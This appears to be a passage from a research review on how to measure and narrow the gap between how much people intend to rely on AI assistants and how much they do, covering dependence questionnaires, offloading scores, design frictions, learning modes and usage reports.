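The trial also tested a different kind of help, since its assistant gave direct answers unless professors switched it to a tutoring mode. Only two professors had that mode on at the end of term. About 74% of students' requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and fewer than 1% were for feedback on their own work. Jing Liu and colleagues suggest that the assistant may have replaced some of the course's existing activities.

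The low take-up also shows that people do not necessarily come to rely on an assistant just because they have one. But students could use other AI tools, so those who ignored the university's assistant may still have worked with AI.

### Whether people notice, and what they do next

People who notice a skill fading can practise it or decide they no longer need it. The chess players believed the help button was bad for their game, and all ten of the Korean diary participants thought LLMs had hindered their learning. In other settings a decline would be hard to spot. An endoscopist can't count the polyps she has missed, so she could get worse at finding them without realising it.

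People can also become more confident without learning more. *Does AI Change How Students Learn?* compares two sections of a university course, one with access to AI and one without. The students with AI did no better in exams, but they felt more confident and intended more strongly to keep using it. With only two sections, other differences could explain the result. Grace Liu and colleagues asked people how they had used the AI, but don't report whether those who did worse without it knew they had done worse.

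Hardly any of these studies measured how much people chose to use AI afterwards, so few tested the last step of the loop, in which weaker skills lead people to rely on AI more. Grace Liu and colleagues propose a similar loop, in which people get used to quick answers, unaided work starts to feel harder, and they hand over more of it. But they took the AI away before testing people, so participants could not choose to use it more. Shen and Tamkin did not track how much the engineers used AI after the quiz, and in the Norwegian trial the researchers decided when doctors had AI.

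Yu and colleagues found that people who had just used a chatbot were more likely to use it again, but didn't test whether those people had become worse at working alone. The chess experiment measured both skill and use, but players with the button improved over the 12 weeks, so fading skills can't explain why they asked for more and more help.

Researchers could test the loop by repeating the fraction experiment and giving everyone access to the AI for a final set of problems. If people who had received answers then asked for more help than the control group, the cause might be lost practice or carryover from having just used the AI. A third group could help separate these causes by getting hints as often as the first group got answers. If the hint group kept its skills but still asked for more help than the control group, carryover would be the more likely cause.

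In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) proposes a larger version of this kind of research. Researchers would link records of consenting users' AI use to their results on tests taken without AI, and would vary whether the AI gave users answers, hints or feedback. Fan argues that without such data, nobody can tell whether AI is eroding the population's ability to acquire skills.

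## How to measure unintended dependence

Most researchers have used questionnaires to find out whether people rely on an AI assistant more than they want to, and whether they would struggle to cut back. Researchers can't learn either from a log of how many requests someone sends or a test of how well they write alone.

### Questionnaires about dependence

*LLM-D12* (Yankouskaya, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) presents 12 statements that people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). Six cover *instrumental dependency*, such as feeling less confident about decisions without the LLM or turning to it for decisions one could make alone with some effort. The other six cover *relationship dependency*, such as treating the LLM as a companion or telling it about one's private life.

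The researchers started with 26 statements and tested them on 526 British users. In half of the sample, they found two groups of statements that people tended to answer alike, and they confirmed the same groups in the other half. People with high scores also tended to trust LLMs more, use them more often and score higher on a test of internet addiction. These checks show that the statements belong together, but not that high scorers want to use AI less or would find it hard to do so.

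One of the questionnaire's original 26 statements concerned use beyond what people had planned. It first read "I spend more time on LLM than originally planned". After a pilot study, the researchers reversed it to make it sound less accusing, so that people who agreed were saying they spent exactly the time they needed. Answers to the new version didn't vary consistently with answers to the other statements, and the researchers dropped it.

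The wording of some questionnaire statements may cause problems, because people often misread statements that run in the opposite direction to the others. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* dropped seven statements for this reason, in all of which agreeing meant being less dependent. The one reversed statement it kept, about using the LLM solely as a tool, fitted less well than the others. *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model* (2026) also identifies one relationship statement as a candidate for removal.

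Of the 12 remaining statements, the closest to any of the four gaps is about using the LLM without realising how much time one spends immersed in it. It resembles the awareness gap, but people can agree with it only if they have noticed that they lose track. The analyst, who believes she sent 30 requests when she sent 40, would have no reason to agree.

*Generative artificial intelligence dependency* (Goh, 2025) tested the Generative AI Dependency Scale on 1,223 people in the United States and Singapore. The scale covers preoccupation with AI, negative consequences of using it, and withdrawal. People who took it twice got similar scores (an agreement of 0.85, where 1 is perfect). High scorers procrastinated more, felt lonelier and did worse on tasks. None of the scale's three parts compares how much people use AI with how much they expected, wanted or planned to use it, although people who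 notice negative consequences may well want to use it less.

Scales of problematic use come closer to measuring unintended dependence. The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale has 11 statements, which are based on the criteria for internet gaming disorder in the standard American manual of mental disorders and cover loss of control. PsyPost's *People with attachment anxiety are more vulnerable to problematic AI use* describes another scale with a statement about trying and failing to cut back. Anyone who agrees with that statement uses AI more than they planned to and has found it hard to use it less, which makes their dependence unintended.

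Researchers usually add up the answers to questionnaires about AI dependence, so two people could get the same high score for different reasons. One may keep failing to cut back, while the other thinks about AI a lot and gets irritable without it. Researchers interested in unintended dependence should report the answers about failed attempts to cut back separately.

### The dispute over addiction

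Many of these questionnaires began as measures of something else. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use and found scales adapted from research on social media, smartphones and computers. One study of companion chatbots included seven statements from a fast-food addiction scale. The reviewers object that such scales assume problematic AI use works like gambling or gaming, which researchers should be testing.

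The questions also often don't match the study's subject. The reviewers checked seven studies that set out to examine overreliance on AI for thinking. Only two mainly asked about that, three used addiction-style questions, and two used mixed or unclear measures. Their results could therefore describe different things under the same name.

A more serious objection is that addiction-style statements can make ordinary heavy use look like an illness. One scale in the review includes statements about always preferring ChatGPT for finding information and feeling uncomfortable without it. A translator who is happy with her AI tools could agree with both. In the Spanish study, people who used LLMs several times a day scored higher on instrumental dependency than those who used them less than daily, but the groups did not differ on relationship dependency.

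Still, these scores reflect more than how much people use LLMs. In the British study, how often, where and how people used LLMs accounted for only 16% of the variation in instrumental dependency. That figure may be too low for the wider population, because nearly everyone in the sample was a frequent user, with an average of 8.5 on a scale from 0 to 10.

Clinicians would need much stronger evidence to diagnose an addiction. *Is generative AI use causing mental health problems?* considers applying the World Health Organization's criteria for gaming disorder to AI use. Patients would have to put AI before other important activities, lose control over their use, continue despite harm and suffer serious effects on their lives, such as losing a job they could no longer do without AI. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* (Vasiliu, 2026) does not treat problematic use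 as an established diagnosis, and *People are not becoming "AIholic"* (Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux, 2025) questions the concept of ChatGPT addiction itself.

A 2026 review led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo supports this caution. Dolan (2026) reports in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* that the reviewers examined 12 studies and found no proof that people's bonds with AI amount to a distinct behavioural addiction. Those studies concerned robots and chatbots that people use socially, so they provide little evidence about someone who relies on an assistant for budgets. The reviewers had lost the records of their original search and describe their set of studies as incomplete.

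The lack of proof is partly due to the quality of the research. Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, assessed 22 studies that collected data on dependence, attachment and related subjects. Yan rated the evidence from six as moderate and from the other 16 as weaker.

Unintended dependence is worth measuring even when it isn't an addiction. If the analyst tried to use the assistant less and failed, but didn't lose her job or neglect her friends, she would fall far short of a clinical diagnosis. Yankouskaya and colleagues make a similar distinction, arguing that dependency on an LLM does not necessarily mean that anything is wrong with the user.

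### How the user and the AI divide the work

Other researchers have tried to measure reliance from what people do. In May 2026, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, proposed a method that estimates how much of a task's mental work a person hands to AI. It has four steps:

1. Software records the person's clicks and keystrokes and takes screenshots.
2. An AI model turns the recording into a list of steps, such as writing a function or checking a page.
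3. A model finds the steps that involved AI and replaces each with the steps an average person would have needed without it.
4. The researchers calculate the share of steps that AI saved.

offloading score = (steps without AI − steps actually taken) ÷ steps without AI

Suppose the analyst writes a funding report in 20 steps, two of which involve the assistant. If she would have needed 12 steps to replace those two, the whole report would have taken 30 without the assistant. Her score is (30 − 20) ÷ 30, or 0.33.

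To test the method, the researchers hired 40 freelance developers to build small web applications with any AI tools they liked. Half had one hour and half had four. Earlier research suggests that people under time pressure rely more on tools, so a good measure should give the one-hour group a higher score. The one-hour group scored 0.45 and the four-hour group scored 0.31.

The two groups took almost the same number of AI-assisted steps, 17 with one hour and 18 with four hours. But the one-hour group handed more over to the AI each time and was about twice as likely to use the AI's output almost unchanged.

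A simpler calculation would have distinguished the groups too. AI-assisted steps made up an average of 16% of the work in the one-hour group and 10% in the four-hour group, which was also a statistically significant difference. The study therefore doesn't show that researchers need a model to estimate how people would have worked without AI.

Padmakumar and colleagues also conclude that self-reports failed to distinguish the groups, because both groups rated their mental workload at about 3.6. But workload ratings don't measure reliance. A tight deadline makes work feel harder and AI makes it feel easier, so the two effects could have cancelled out. The researchers also asked participants how they thought they had divided the work with the AI. Comparing those answers with the scores would be a fairer test of whether people know how much they rely on AI.

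The method counts all steps equally, although choosing a report's main argument takes more thought than formatting a table. It also compares everyone with an average person, so an expert who could have written a function in two steps gets the same score for offloading it as a beginner who would have needed ten.

A high score also doesn't mean that someone relies on AI too much. Across all 40 developers, the score correlated only weakly (−0.15) with how well they understood the finished code. The correlation strengthened to −0.44 when the researchers left out 11 people who had relied heavily on AI and still understood their code, but removing people who don't fit a pattern usually makes it look stronger. Five of those 11 said they had used AI for features they didn't know how to build, so they may have been learning from it.

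The score could measure unintended reliance if researchers asked people beforehand how much of a task they wanted to hand over to the AI. If the analyst wanted to hand over a tenth of her report and scored 0.33, her preference gap would be 0.23.

### Why counting messages misleads

Counting messages can give a misleading measure of how much someone relies on an AI assistant. Suppose an analyst sends one message on Monday asking the assistant to write a grant application, and submits the result. On Tuesday she writes another application herself and sends 12 messages asking for criticism. Her message count is 12 times as high on Tuesday, though the assistant did more of the writing on Monday.

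*RelianceScope* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by looking at both how people ask for help and what they do with the answer. It rates each as passive, active or constructive, which gives nine combinations. Asking for the finished code is passive, asking about a particular error is active, and asking for a hint instead of the answer is constructive. Likewise, a student can paste the answer in (passive), adapt it (active), or use it as a starting point for her own work (constructive).

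The researchers classified how 79 students asked a chatbot for help and used its answers when given 20 minutes to build a to-do list application. In 44% of 427 exchanges, students asked passively and used the answer passively. They did so about as often with material they already knew as with material they had yet to learn. Students who asked specific questions but used the answers passively tended to do worse on a later test, while those who asked passively but built their own code from the answers tended to do better. The other seven combinations of asking and using had no clear relationship with test scores.

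In a survey, most students said they were cautious about relying on AI and limited their use of it. That is hard to reconcile with 44% of exchanges being passive, although a few students could account for many of those. Students' ratings of their own motivation and of how well they monitored their learning did not predict how they used the chatbot either.

Some students got more help than they had wanted because they couldn't phrase their questions narrowly enough. They asked broad questions and received complete solutions. A limit on messages would not close this gap between intention and behaviour, and better self-control might not either.

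The study also shows that one chatbot's logs can easily omit the heaviest use. The researchers excluded 11 students who had pasted in code from elsewhere, presumably from another chatbot. Judged by the course chatbot's logs alone, these students would have looked unusually independent.

#### Checking questionnaires against other evidence

Questionnaires can also distinguish kinds of reliance. Hossain and Nawmi (2026), in *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing*, developed 20 statements that separate, among other types, students who hand over only surface tasks from those who also hand over the ideas and arguments. The "multi-source validation" in the title consists of a survey of 382 students at one American university and interviews with 14 of them, so both sources depend on what students say about themselves.

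NTU's *Measuring undergraduate students' reliance on generative AI during problem solving* describes a stronger check on an earlier scale, in which researchers compared the answers of high-scoring groups with their chat histories. This can show whether students who report a certain kind of reliance behave that way, but it misses students who rely heavily on AI without realising it, because they would have low scores. To find them, researchers would have to read low scorers' chat histories too.

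### A study that combines the measures

No single measure covers both what people want and what they do. A research team could combine them in a study of about three months:

| Week | What the researchers do |
|---|---|
| Before the start | Test participants' writing without AI |
| 1–4 | Ask each Monday for a forecast, an ideal and a limit, record use all week, and ask on Friday how much people think they used AI |
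| 5 | Show participants their records, ask again for their ideal, and offer a binding limit |
| 6 | Apply the limit to a random half of those who want it |
| 7–8 | Record use without a limit |
| 9 | Block AI assistants for a random half of all participants |
| 10–12 | Record use again, then repeat the writing test |

The recording, the limit and the block would have to cover every assistant on people's phones and computers. Otherwise, someone who reached her limit in ChatGPT could open Claude.

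The researchers would measure how much people want the limit by asking them the most they would pay for it, or the smallest payment they would accept to put up with it. A randomly drawn price would then determine whether the deal went ahead, as in the bidding experiment by Anthis and colleagues. To test whether the limit helps, the researchers would apply it to only half of the people who want it and compare them with the other half, who want it just as much.

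Researchers should test people's skills rather than ask people to rate them. In *Beyond AI Literacy*, Verí (2026) combined three studies that compared people's ratings of their own knowledge of AI with their test scores, and found an average correlation of just 0.06. All three studies came from one research programme and concerned knowledge of AI, but people may judge their own writing just as poorly.

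#### One participant, three explanations

Suppose the analyst takes part. She has 20 writing tasks a week, and the researchers count how many first drafts the assistant writes. On the first Monday she expects it to write six, would ideally like five, and sets a limit of seven. It writes 12, and on Friday she remembers nine. Her forecast gap is six drafts, her preference gap seven, her follow-through gap five and her awareness gap three.

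These figures show that she relies on AI more than she intended, but not why. The rest of the study could go in three ways:

| Result | Lost self-control | Learning | Workplace pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her forecast in week 4 | 7 drafts | 12 | 12 |
| Her ideal after seeing the record | 5 drafts | 12 | 5 |
| A limit of seven drafts | She would pay $10 for it | She would want $40 to accept it | She would want $60 to accept it |
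| The same limit with later deadlines | She would pay $10 for it | She would want $40 to accept it | She would pay $10 for it |
| Drafts in the first week after the block | 8 | 12 | 12 |
| Drafts two weeks later | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Drafts in a week without deadlines | 11 | 12 | 5 |

After a month of getting 12 drafts, she still wants five if she has lost self-control, but wants all 12 if she has learned that the assistant writes good ones. Moving her deadlines changes her answer about the limit only if she is under workplace pressure. The second offer, which includes moving her deadlines, is therefore the most useful test for such pressure, and the researchers would need her employer's cooperation to make it.

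The researchers need both her forecasts and her answer about the limit. If she fully understands that she lacks self-control, she will correctly predict 12 drafts but want the limit. If she doesn't realise it at all, she will turn down the limit but keep predicting too few drafts.

The writing test could change how we interpret the middle column. Suppose her score falls from 70 to 55 out of 100 over the three months, while her ideal rises from 5 drafts to 12. She may want more help because the assistant is good, or because she now finds it harder to write alone. The lower score wouldn't prove that AI had made her a worse writer, since she could have been tired or less interested the second time. To test whether it had, the researchers would have to assign some people to write without AI for much longer than a week.

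One participant's figures will also vary by chance. She might ask for eight drafts after the block because that week's tasks were easy. The researchers could repeat the block several times with the same person, or compare large groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations in later use, they would need about 390 people in each group. Adjusting for each person's use in the first four weeks could cut that to about 200, if earlier and later use were correlated at 0.7.

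### Assistants that act unprompted

All of these methods assume that users decide each time whether to ask for help. But assistants such as OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse can act without waiting for a request. The analyst might let one answer routine emails and then not think about it for weeks. If she sends it two requests in a week and it answers 60 emails, a count of requests would leave out the 60 emails.

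Researchers could instead count the assistant's actions and ask users about a random sample of them. Suppose the analyst reviews 30 of the week's 60 replies. She is glad the assistant wrote 22, would rather have written six herself, and finds mistakes in the other two. If the sample is typical, her preference gap is about 12 replies a week (6 ÷ 30 × 60). The mistakes are a separate problem and don't count toward this gap. If she believes the assistant answers 35 emails a week, she also has an awareness gap of 25 (60 − 35).

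The offloading score could still work if it counted only the tasks people would otherwise have done themselves. The current score counts every task as one of these, but an unprompted assistant also does things that nobody would otherwise have done. If the analyst would have left 20 of the 60 emails unanswered, the assistant replaced her work on only 40. For the other 20, researchers would have to ask whether she wanted them answered.

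Permissions are another possible unit. Researchers could ask users to list what their assistant may do without checking with them, then compare the list with the assistant's settings. The analyst may have told her assistant to ask before writing to funders, then later clicked "always allow". That one click could let it send hundreds of emails she had meant to approve, so researchers would study the moment she gave the permission.

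Assistants that act without being prompted let people keep relying on AI by doing nothing. To measure this, researchers could switch off one of the assistant's permissions for randomly chosen users, tell them, and let them restore it with a click. A user who never restores it had probably kept it only because they hadn't thought about it. A user who restores it within the hour may value the help or feel unable to manage without it, and the researchers would have to ask which.

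People may also supervise such assistants poorly, by giving them more access than a task requires or by accepting an assistant's report that it has finished as proof that it did the work. Verí reviewed 24 publications on measuring people's competence with AI and found no validated test of an individual that covers the full range of supervision skills, including setting permissions, checking the assistant's work and recovering from its errors.

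## Design and disclosure choices that could narrow the gap

A change to an AI assistant can make people use it less without bringing their use closer to what they want. Suppose the analyst sends 40 requests a week but wants to send only 28 of them. If the assistant refused 12 requests at random, her total would match her ideal. But about eight of the refusals would block help she wanted, and she would still get help about eight times when she would rather have worked alone.

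Most experiments on the design of assistants can't detect a gap between intended and actual reliance, because they measure accuracy, learning or total use but not how much help people wanted.

### Slowing people down

Designers call an obstacle they add on purpose a *friction*. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) compared six kinds. They asked 24 people to each write eight paragraphs of 50 to 80 words: one with each kind of friction, one with an ordinary chatbot and one alone. After each paragraph, participants rated how strongly they felt the writing was their own.

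| Design | What it did | Ownership (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | Answered at once | 2.00 |
| Hold Reveal | Showed the answer only while the user held down four keys | 3.00 |
| User Echo | Asked for the user's own attempt before answering | 3.04 |
| Timer Lockout | Showed the answer for 15 seconds at a time | 3.21 |
| Less is More | Gave one sentence per reply | 3.38 |
| Think Multiplier | Required prompts of at least 20 words and gave replies half as long | 3.92 |
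| Elenchus | Replied only with questions | 4.25 |
| No chatbot | | 4.71 |

Many participants may have wanted this greater sense of ownership. Before the tasks, they tended to agree that they lacked control over their writing when they used AI (median 4 out of 5). But the researchers told them to use the chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether friction would have led them to use it less, or to use it only for the paragraphs they wanted help with.

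The benefits also took time. People needed 3.15 minutes per paragraph with the ordinary chatbot and more than twice as long with Think Multiplier. All six designs took longer on average than writing without a chatbot.

The same obstacle could help one person and annoy another. One participant liked the chatbot that only asked questions, because it suggested things to think about. Another, who already knew what to argue and wanted supporting information, found the questions frustrating. Some participants got around the 20-word minimum. One added strings of repeated letters, and another pasted in the chatbot's earlier answers.

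Adding friction can also increase the number of messages people send. When the chatbot gave only one sentence at a time, people sent about six messages per paragraph instead of two, even though they did more of the writing themselves.

Another option is to make people wait. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) describes earlier research in which people skimmed when there was too little friction and felt burdened when there was too much. Chen and Gero tried long waits while developing their designs but dropped them, because the waits seemed like a punishment in a conversation of short exchanges.

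#### Thinking before seeing the answer

Some designs, called *cognitive forcing functions*, make people think before they accept advice. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where a doctor may have to name an alternative diagnosis before settling on one. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested such designs with AI advice. According to the summary in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the designs reduced overreliance more than explanations of the AI's advice did, but people often found the most effective ones frustrating.

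That result concerns wrong advice, not unwanted requests. A thinking prompt might also discourage the analyst from asking, but fewer accepted errors would not be evidence of that.

#### Hints before answers

The best evidence for giving hints comes from education. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (2026) describes a trial with roughly a thousand secondary-school students. Compared with students who had never had a chatbot, those with an ordinary one did better in practice but worse in a later exam without it. A version that guided students with questions kept the gain in practice and removed the loss in the exam. The chess experiment with the help button suggests the same conclusion.

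Guidance can also change the kind of help students get from an LLM without reducing how often they ask for it. In *Beyond Access* (2026), a study of undergraduates learning statistics, 41% of students with guided access to an LLM worked through stepwise hints, compared with 7% of those with unrestricted access. The guided students also sent more messages per session (17 against 11).

Hints probably bring AI use closer to what students want when they want to learn, as most of the German ninth-graders said they did. But other students may only want to finish an assignment. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) reports that students ignored a tutor's guidance 49.0% of the time, reworded their question to avoid it 20.8% of the time, and asked directly for the answer 18.3% of the time. The title refers to what teachers wish, not what students intend, so some of these students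 may have given in to temptation while others did what they had planned.

### Withholding advice

An assistant could also stay silent when it has little to add. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested how people respond to this in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*. In their experiment, 455 participants each made eight personal finance decisions, such as which credit card to choose. They picked an option, saw the AI's advice and could then change their choice.

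The researchers told one group that the AI would give advice only when it judged that its advice would help. In fact, it replied "No advice available" on two of the middle four decisions, chosen at random. The other group received advice every time. On the last two decisions, the AI advised everyone, and the researchers counted how often people switched to its recommendation.

| | Advice every time | Advice sometimes withheld |
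|---|---|---|
| 115 people who rated their financial skills highest | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| The other 340 | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The self-rated experts accepted more advice after the AI had sometimes withheld it. The others accepted slightly less, though that drop could be due to chance. Because there were three times as many people in the second group as in the first, the two changes almost exactly cancelled out. A company that looked only at the overall average would conclude that withholding advice made no difference.

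Wolczynski and colleagues think that silence spared the experts the effort of weighing every recommendation. But the experts who always got advice may also have stopped listening because some of it was pointless. On two of the middle decisions, their group was told to switch to a different good option, even if their first choice had been just as good. The researchers included this advice because a selective system would leave it out, but a system could also do that without ever announcing that it had no advice.

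The experiment did not measure how much advice people wanted, but its result suggests that making AI speak less often may not reduce reliance. If the analyst considers herself good at budgets, an assistant that comments on only half of them might lead her to accept more of its comments than she otherwise would.

### Limits that people set for themselves

When people choose their own limits, designers don't have to guess what they want. Allcott and colleagues found that such limits reduced social media use substantially. It is hard to decide how strict the limits should be. Lukoff and colleagues note that iPhone users can dismiss a time limit by tapping "Ignore Limit", but that people tend to get frustrated with software they can't override and stop using it. They also describe research in which people started with demanding limits and gradually moved to easier ones, while still hoping to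 return to the demanding ones.

Time limits also block both wanted and unwanted use. Someone who sets a limit to watch fewer comedy clips on YouTube will lose access to programming lessons too when her time runs out. Lukoff and colleagues therefore built a YouTube app called SwitchTube with two modes. Explore Mode opened with recommended videos, and Focus Mode opened with a search box. They recruited 46 people who wanted to change how they used YouTube, and each spent a week with only Explore Mode, a week with only Focus Mode, and a week in which they could switch between the two.

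When people could switch, they felt more in control and more satisfied, and their viewing matched their goals more closely. This is the kind of result needed to judge whether a design narrows the gap, although it is self-reported and each version lasted only a week. It also suggests that a limit can help even if it is easy to override. People could leave Focus Mode at any time, but starting there let them look for what they had come for before seeing anything tempting.

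Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *State Your Intention to Steer Your Attention*, used AI to compare people's behaviour directly with their plans. In their system, users type what they intend to do on their computer and answer a couple of clarifying questions. An LLM then checks the screen every two seconds and sends a gentle reminder if the user drifts from the plan. Over three weeks, 22 people tried this system, a simpler one that only reminded them of their intention, and one that only recorded what they did.

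An LLM estimated that people were off task 10.4% of the time with the AI system, compared with 16.6% with the simple reminder. Participants also rated their activity as closer to their intentions with the AI system (4.44 against 4.23). Some found the notifications a burden.

A similar system could help people rely on AI only as much as they intend. On Monday the analyst might tell her assistant that she wants help with budgets but wants to write her own thank-you notes. If she asked for a thank-you note on Thursday, it would remind her of this and let her decide. In a separate test, Choi and colleagues' system was 88% accurate at judging whether people were on task. If the assistant were that accurate with both wanted and unwanted requests, it would flag about 10 or 11 of her 12 unwanted requests and wrongly interrupt about three of the 28 wanted ones. That is much better than refusing 12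 requests at random, though she could still ignore the reminders.

### Learning modes

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each added a mode that guides students towards an answer with questions and hints. OpenAI launched its version, study mode, in July 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing study mode*, it works by giving the model extra instructions, which let the company make changes quickly but could lead to inconsistent behaviour. In dozens of informal test conversations reported in *TeachLM* (2025), the three companies' learning modes often missed what a student already knew, relied on multiple-choice questions and gave answers away. All three companies have released newer models since.

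OpenAI tested study mode with more than 300 college students preparing for exams. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) reports that students with study mode scored about 15% higher in microeconomics than those without AI, but did not do clearly better in neuroscience. The comparison group studied with Google Search and YouTube, with AI summaries switched off. Since no group used ordinary ChatGPT, the trial can't show whether students learn more with study mode on than off.

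#### Whether people keep them on

ChatGPT's study mode is optional, as Axios' *ChatGPT's new study mode won't give you the answers* (2025) noted at its launch, so a student who plans to work through her homework with hints can switch to ordinary ChatGPT as soon as she gets stuck. The share of students who do this would directly measure the follow-through gap, but OpenAI has released little that helps to calculate it. OpenAI's *Learning never stops* (2026) reports that people have up to 70 million conversations a week with ChatGPT to test what they know, and gives no figure for study mode.

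Evidence from universities suggests that people seldom seek out such modes. *Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants* (2025) describes a course assistant that detected homework questions and prompted students to use a homework mode, which didn't give direct answers. That mode accounted for 54% of conversations. Students had to find a separate practice mode for themselves, and they used it much less. Automatic detection may explain only part of the difference, because students have more reason to ask about homework than to do extra practice. Few professors in the University of Maryland trial had their assistant's tutoring mode switched on.

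Estonia is giving schools an app that asks students questions by default. Thian reports in *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools* that the programme covers about 20,000 students. The programme's head told the e-Governance Academy that students in a ten-school pilot said they enjoyed and trusted the app more. A staff member at a Tallinn school was less sure that students would use the version of ChatGPT made for schools. "Most of them want to use the programs they already use," she told The Innovator's *Focus On AI*. Researchers at the University of Tartu are studying the app's effects. To find out whether it changes how much students rely on AI, they would need to measure students' use of other chatbots at home.

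### Training models to decide less for people

A company can also change how its model answers. Cheng and colleagues studied how people ask AI to settle personal questions, and tested ways to make models settle them less often. They called a response *oracular* if it gave the user an interpretation, a decision or a finished text. If the analyst asks whether to apply for a job, telling her to apply would be oracular, whereas describing what the job involves or asking what attracts her to it would not.

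Cheng and colleagues first tried adding a sentence about the user's goal to each request. Models gave fewer oracular responses when told that the user wanted to work things out for herself, and more when told that she wanted a fast answer. Asking models to think about the user's long-term goals did not clearly help.

The models also had to choose the user's goal themselves from three options: working things out, learning, or getting a fast answer. The commercial models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) assumed the user wanted a fast answer in 49% to 58% of cases. Four smaller models that anyone can download did so in at most 8%. An assistant that has to guess what people want may therefore assume they want it to do more for them.

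The researchers then retrained the four smaller models with *direct preference optimization*, which takes pairs of responses to the same request and adjusts the model to make the preferred one more likely. In each pair, the researchers marked the less oracular response as preferred. Retraining worked about as well as telling the model that the user wanted to work things out.

But the models that became least oracular also got the lowest marks for quality from an automated scoring system. The retrained models asked more clarifying questions, which the system apparently rated as less helpful than an immediate answer.

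#### Two questions, two preferences

People's choices depended on what the researchers asked. In a further experiment, 198 people each compared ten pairs of responses, with one response in each pair from an original model and the other from its retrained version. Half the people chose the response they preferred, and the other half chose the one they would prefer if they wanted to reason about the situation and form their own view.

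| Question | Chose the original response | Chose the retrained response |
|---|---|---|
| Which do you prefer? | 54% | 46% |
| Which would you prefer if you wanted to form your own view? | 47% | 53% |

If both groups had the same tastes, changing the question shifted the overall result by only about seven choices in every hundred. The reported p-values, 0.006 and 0.048, also seem to have been calculated as if each person's ten choices were independent. A stricter analysis might not find a clear majority for the retrained responses in the second group. The difference between the two groups is more reliable, because it is larger than either group's distance from an even split.

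The experiment doesn't establish that the first row reflects temptation and the second what people really want. The researchers told the second group to imagine a goal, so the result shows which response suits people who want to form their own view, not how many people want to. Participants were also judging responses to other people's questions, about a stranger's marriage for example, so they had no decision of their own to make or regret.

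Still, many users may share the goal, since few of the people who donated their chat histories leaned towards being told what to do. A model that always gives the answer would suit those few better than the rest.

#### Training on user ratings

Companies train their models on people's ratings. Most of these ratings, like the first question in the table, capture what a user likes at the time.

Training can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. Suppose a company collects 1,000 comparisons, and people choose the direct answer in 540 of them. A scoring model trained on these comparisons learns to score direct answers slightly higher. If the company then trains its assistant to maximise that score, the assistant may learn to answer directly almost every time, including in the 46% of cases where people preferred the alternative. Developers can limit this effect, for example by teaching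 the scoring model to recognise which requests call for which kind of response.

Students' ratings of tutors show a similar conflict. *Reflective Dialogue or Prompt Refinement?* (2026) found that programming students learned more from a tutor that questioned them than from one that suggested better prompts, but gave the questioning tutor lower ratings. It suggests that students liked being able to copy and paste the suggested prompts. A company choosing between the two tutors by their ratings would have picked the less effective one.

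Cheng and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop in which direct answers lead people to ask for more of them, and people's approval of those answers trains models to be more direct. To interrupt it, a company could ask users at the start of a conversation what they want from it, then ask a week later whether they got it. The later answer would be more useful than an immediate rating, but fewer people would reply, and those who did might not be typical.

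### Telling people about their use

Some people rely on AI more than they want to because they misjudge how much they use it or what it does for them, and information might help them. It is less likely to help people who already know these things and carry on anyway.

A personal usage report most directly addresses the awareness gap. Many people who donated their chat histories were surprised by their reports and said they would change their habits, though they were less sure that the report had made them think more carefully about using AI (an average of 4.83 out of 7). To test whether these reports change behaviour, researchers could give them to a random half of a group and record everyone's use for the next two months. Asking both halves at the end how much they would ideally use AI could show whether the reports had changed people's ideals instead of their habits.

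A weekly total of requests might be enough for the analyst if she had only lost count. A list of the 12 requests she hadn't wanted to make would be more useful, but the assistant could identify them only if she had told it how she wanted to use it.

#### Time savings and lost skills

People could also learn how little time AI saves on short tasks. Yu and colleagues found that people overestimate the saving, but did not test whether telling them so would change how often they used AI.

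Research on reminders suggests that the wording of such a message would matter. Telling people how good their memory was did not reliably stop them from setting too many reminders, but telling them which method was likely to earn more points did. By analogy, a general notice that AI often saves little time might be less effective than a message about a particular task, such as "You could probably do this faster yourself." An assistant would sometimes misjudge this, and people who use AI to save effort might not care about losing a few seconds.

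The chess players would have learned nothing new from a warning about lost skills, since they already believed that the help button was bad for their game. A warning might be more useful to someone who can't see the harm, such as an endoscopist. But the evidence on lost skills is too mixed to support a general warning that using AI makes people worse at their work.

#### Break reminders

OpenAI added break reminders to ChatGPT in August 2025. During a long session, the user sees a suggestion to take a break and can choose to keep chatting. In its announcement, *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), the company said it cared more about whether people had done what they came to do than about how long they spent. It gave no evidence that people who saw a reminder stopped, or that those who stopped were glad they had.

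A reminder based on time has the same weakness as a time limit. It may interrupt someone who has nearly finished a long piece of work that she is happy with. It will also miss people who use AI too often in short bursts, as the analyst would if she opened her assistant 40 times a week for two minutes at a time.

### Reminder laws

Some US states now require reminders, but mainly for *companion chatbots*, which hold continuing, human-like conversations with users. By September 2026, 12 states had passed laws on such products (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*). The laws in California, New York and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

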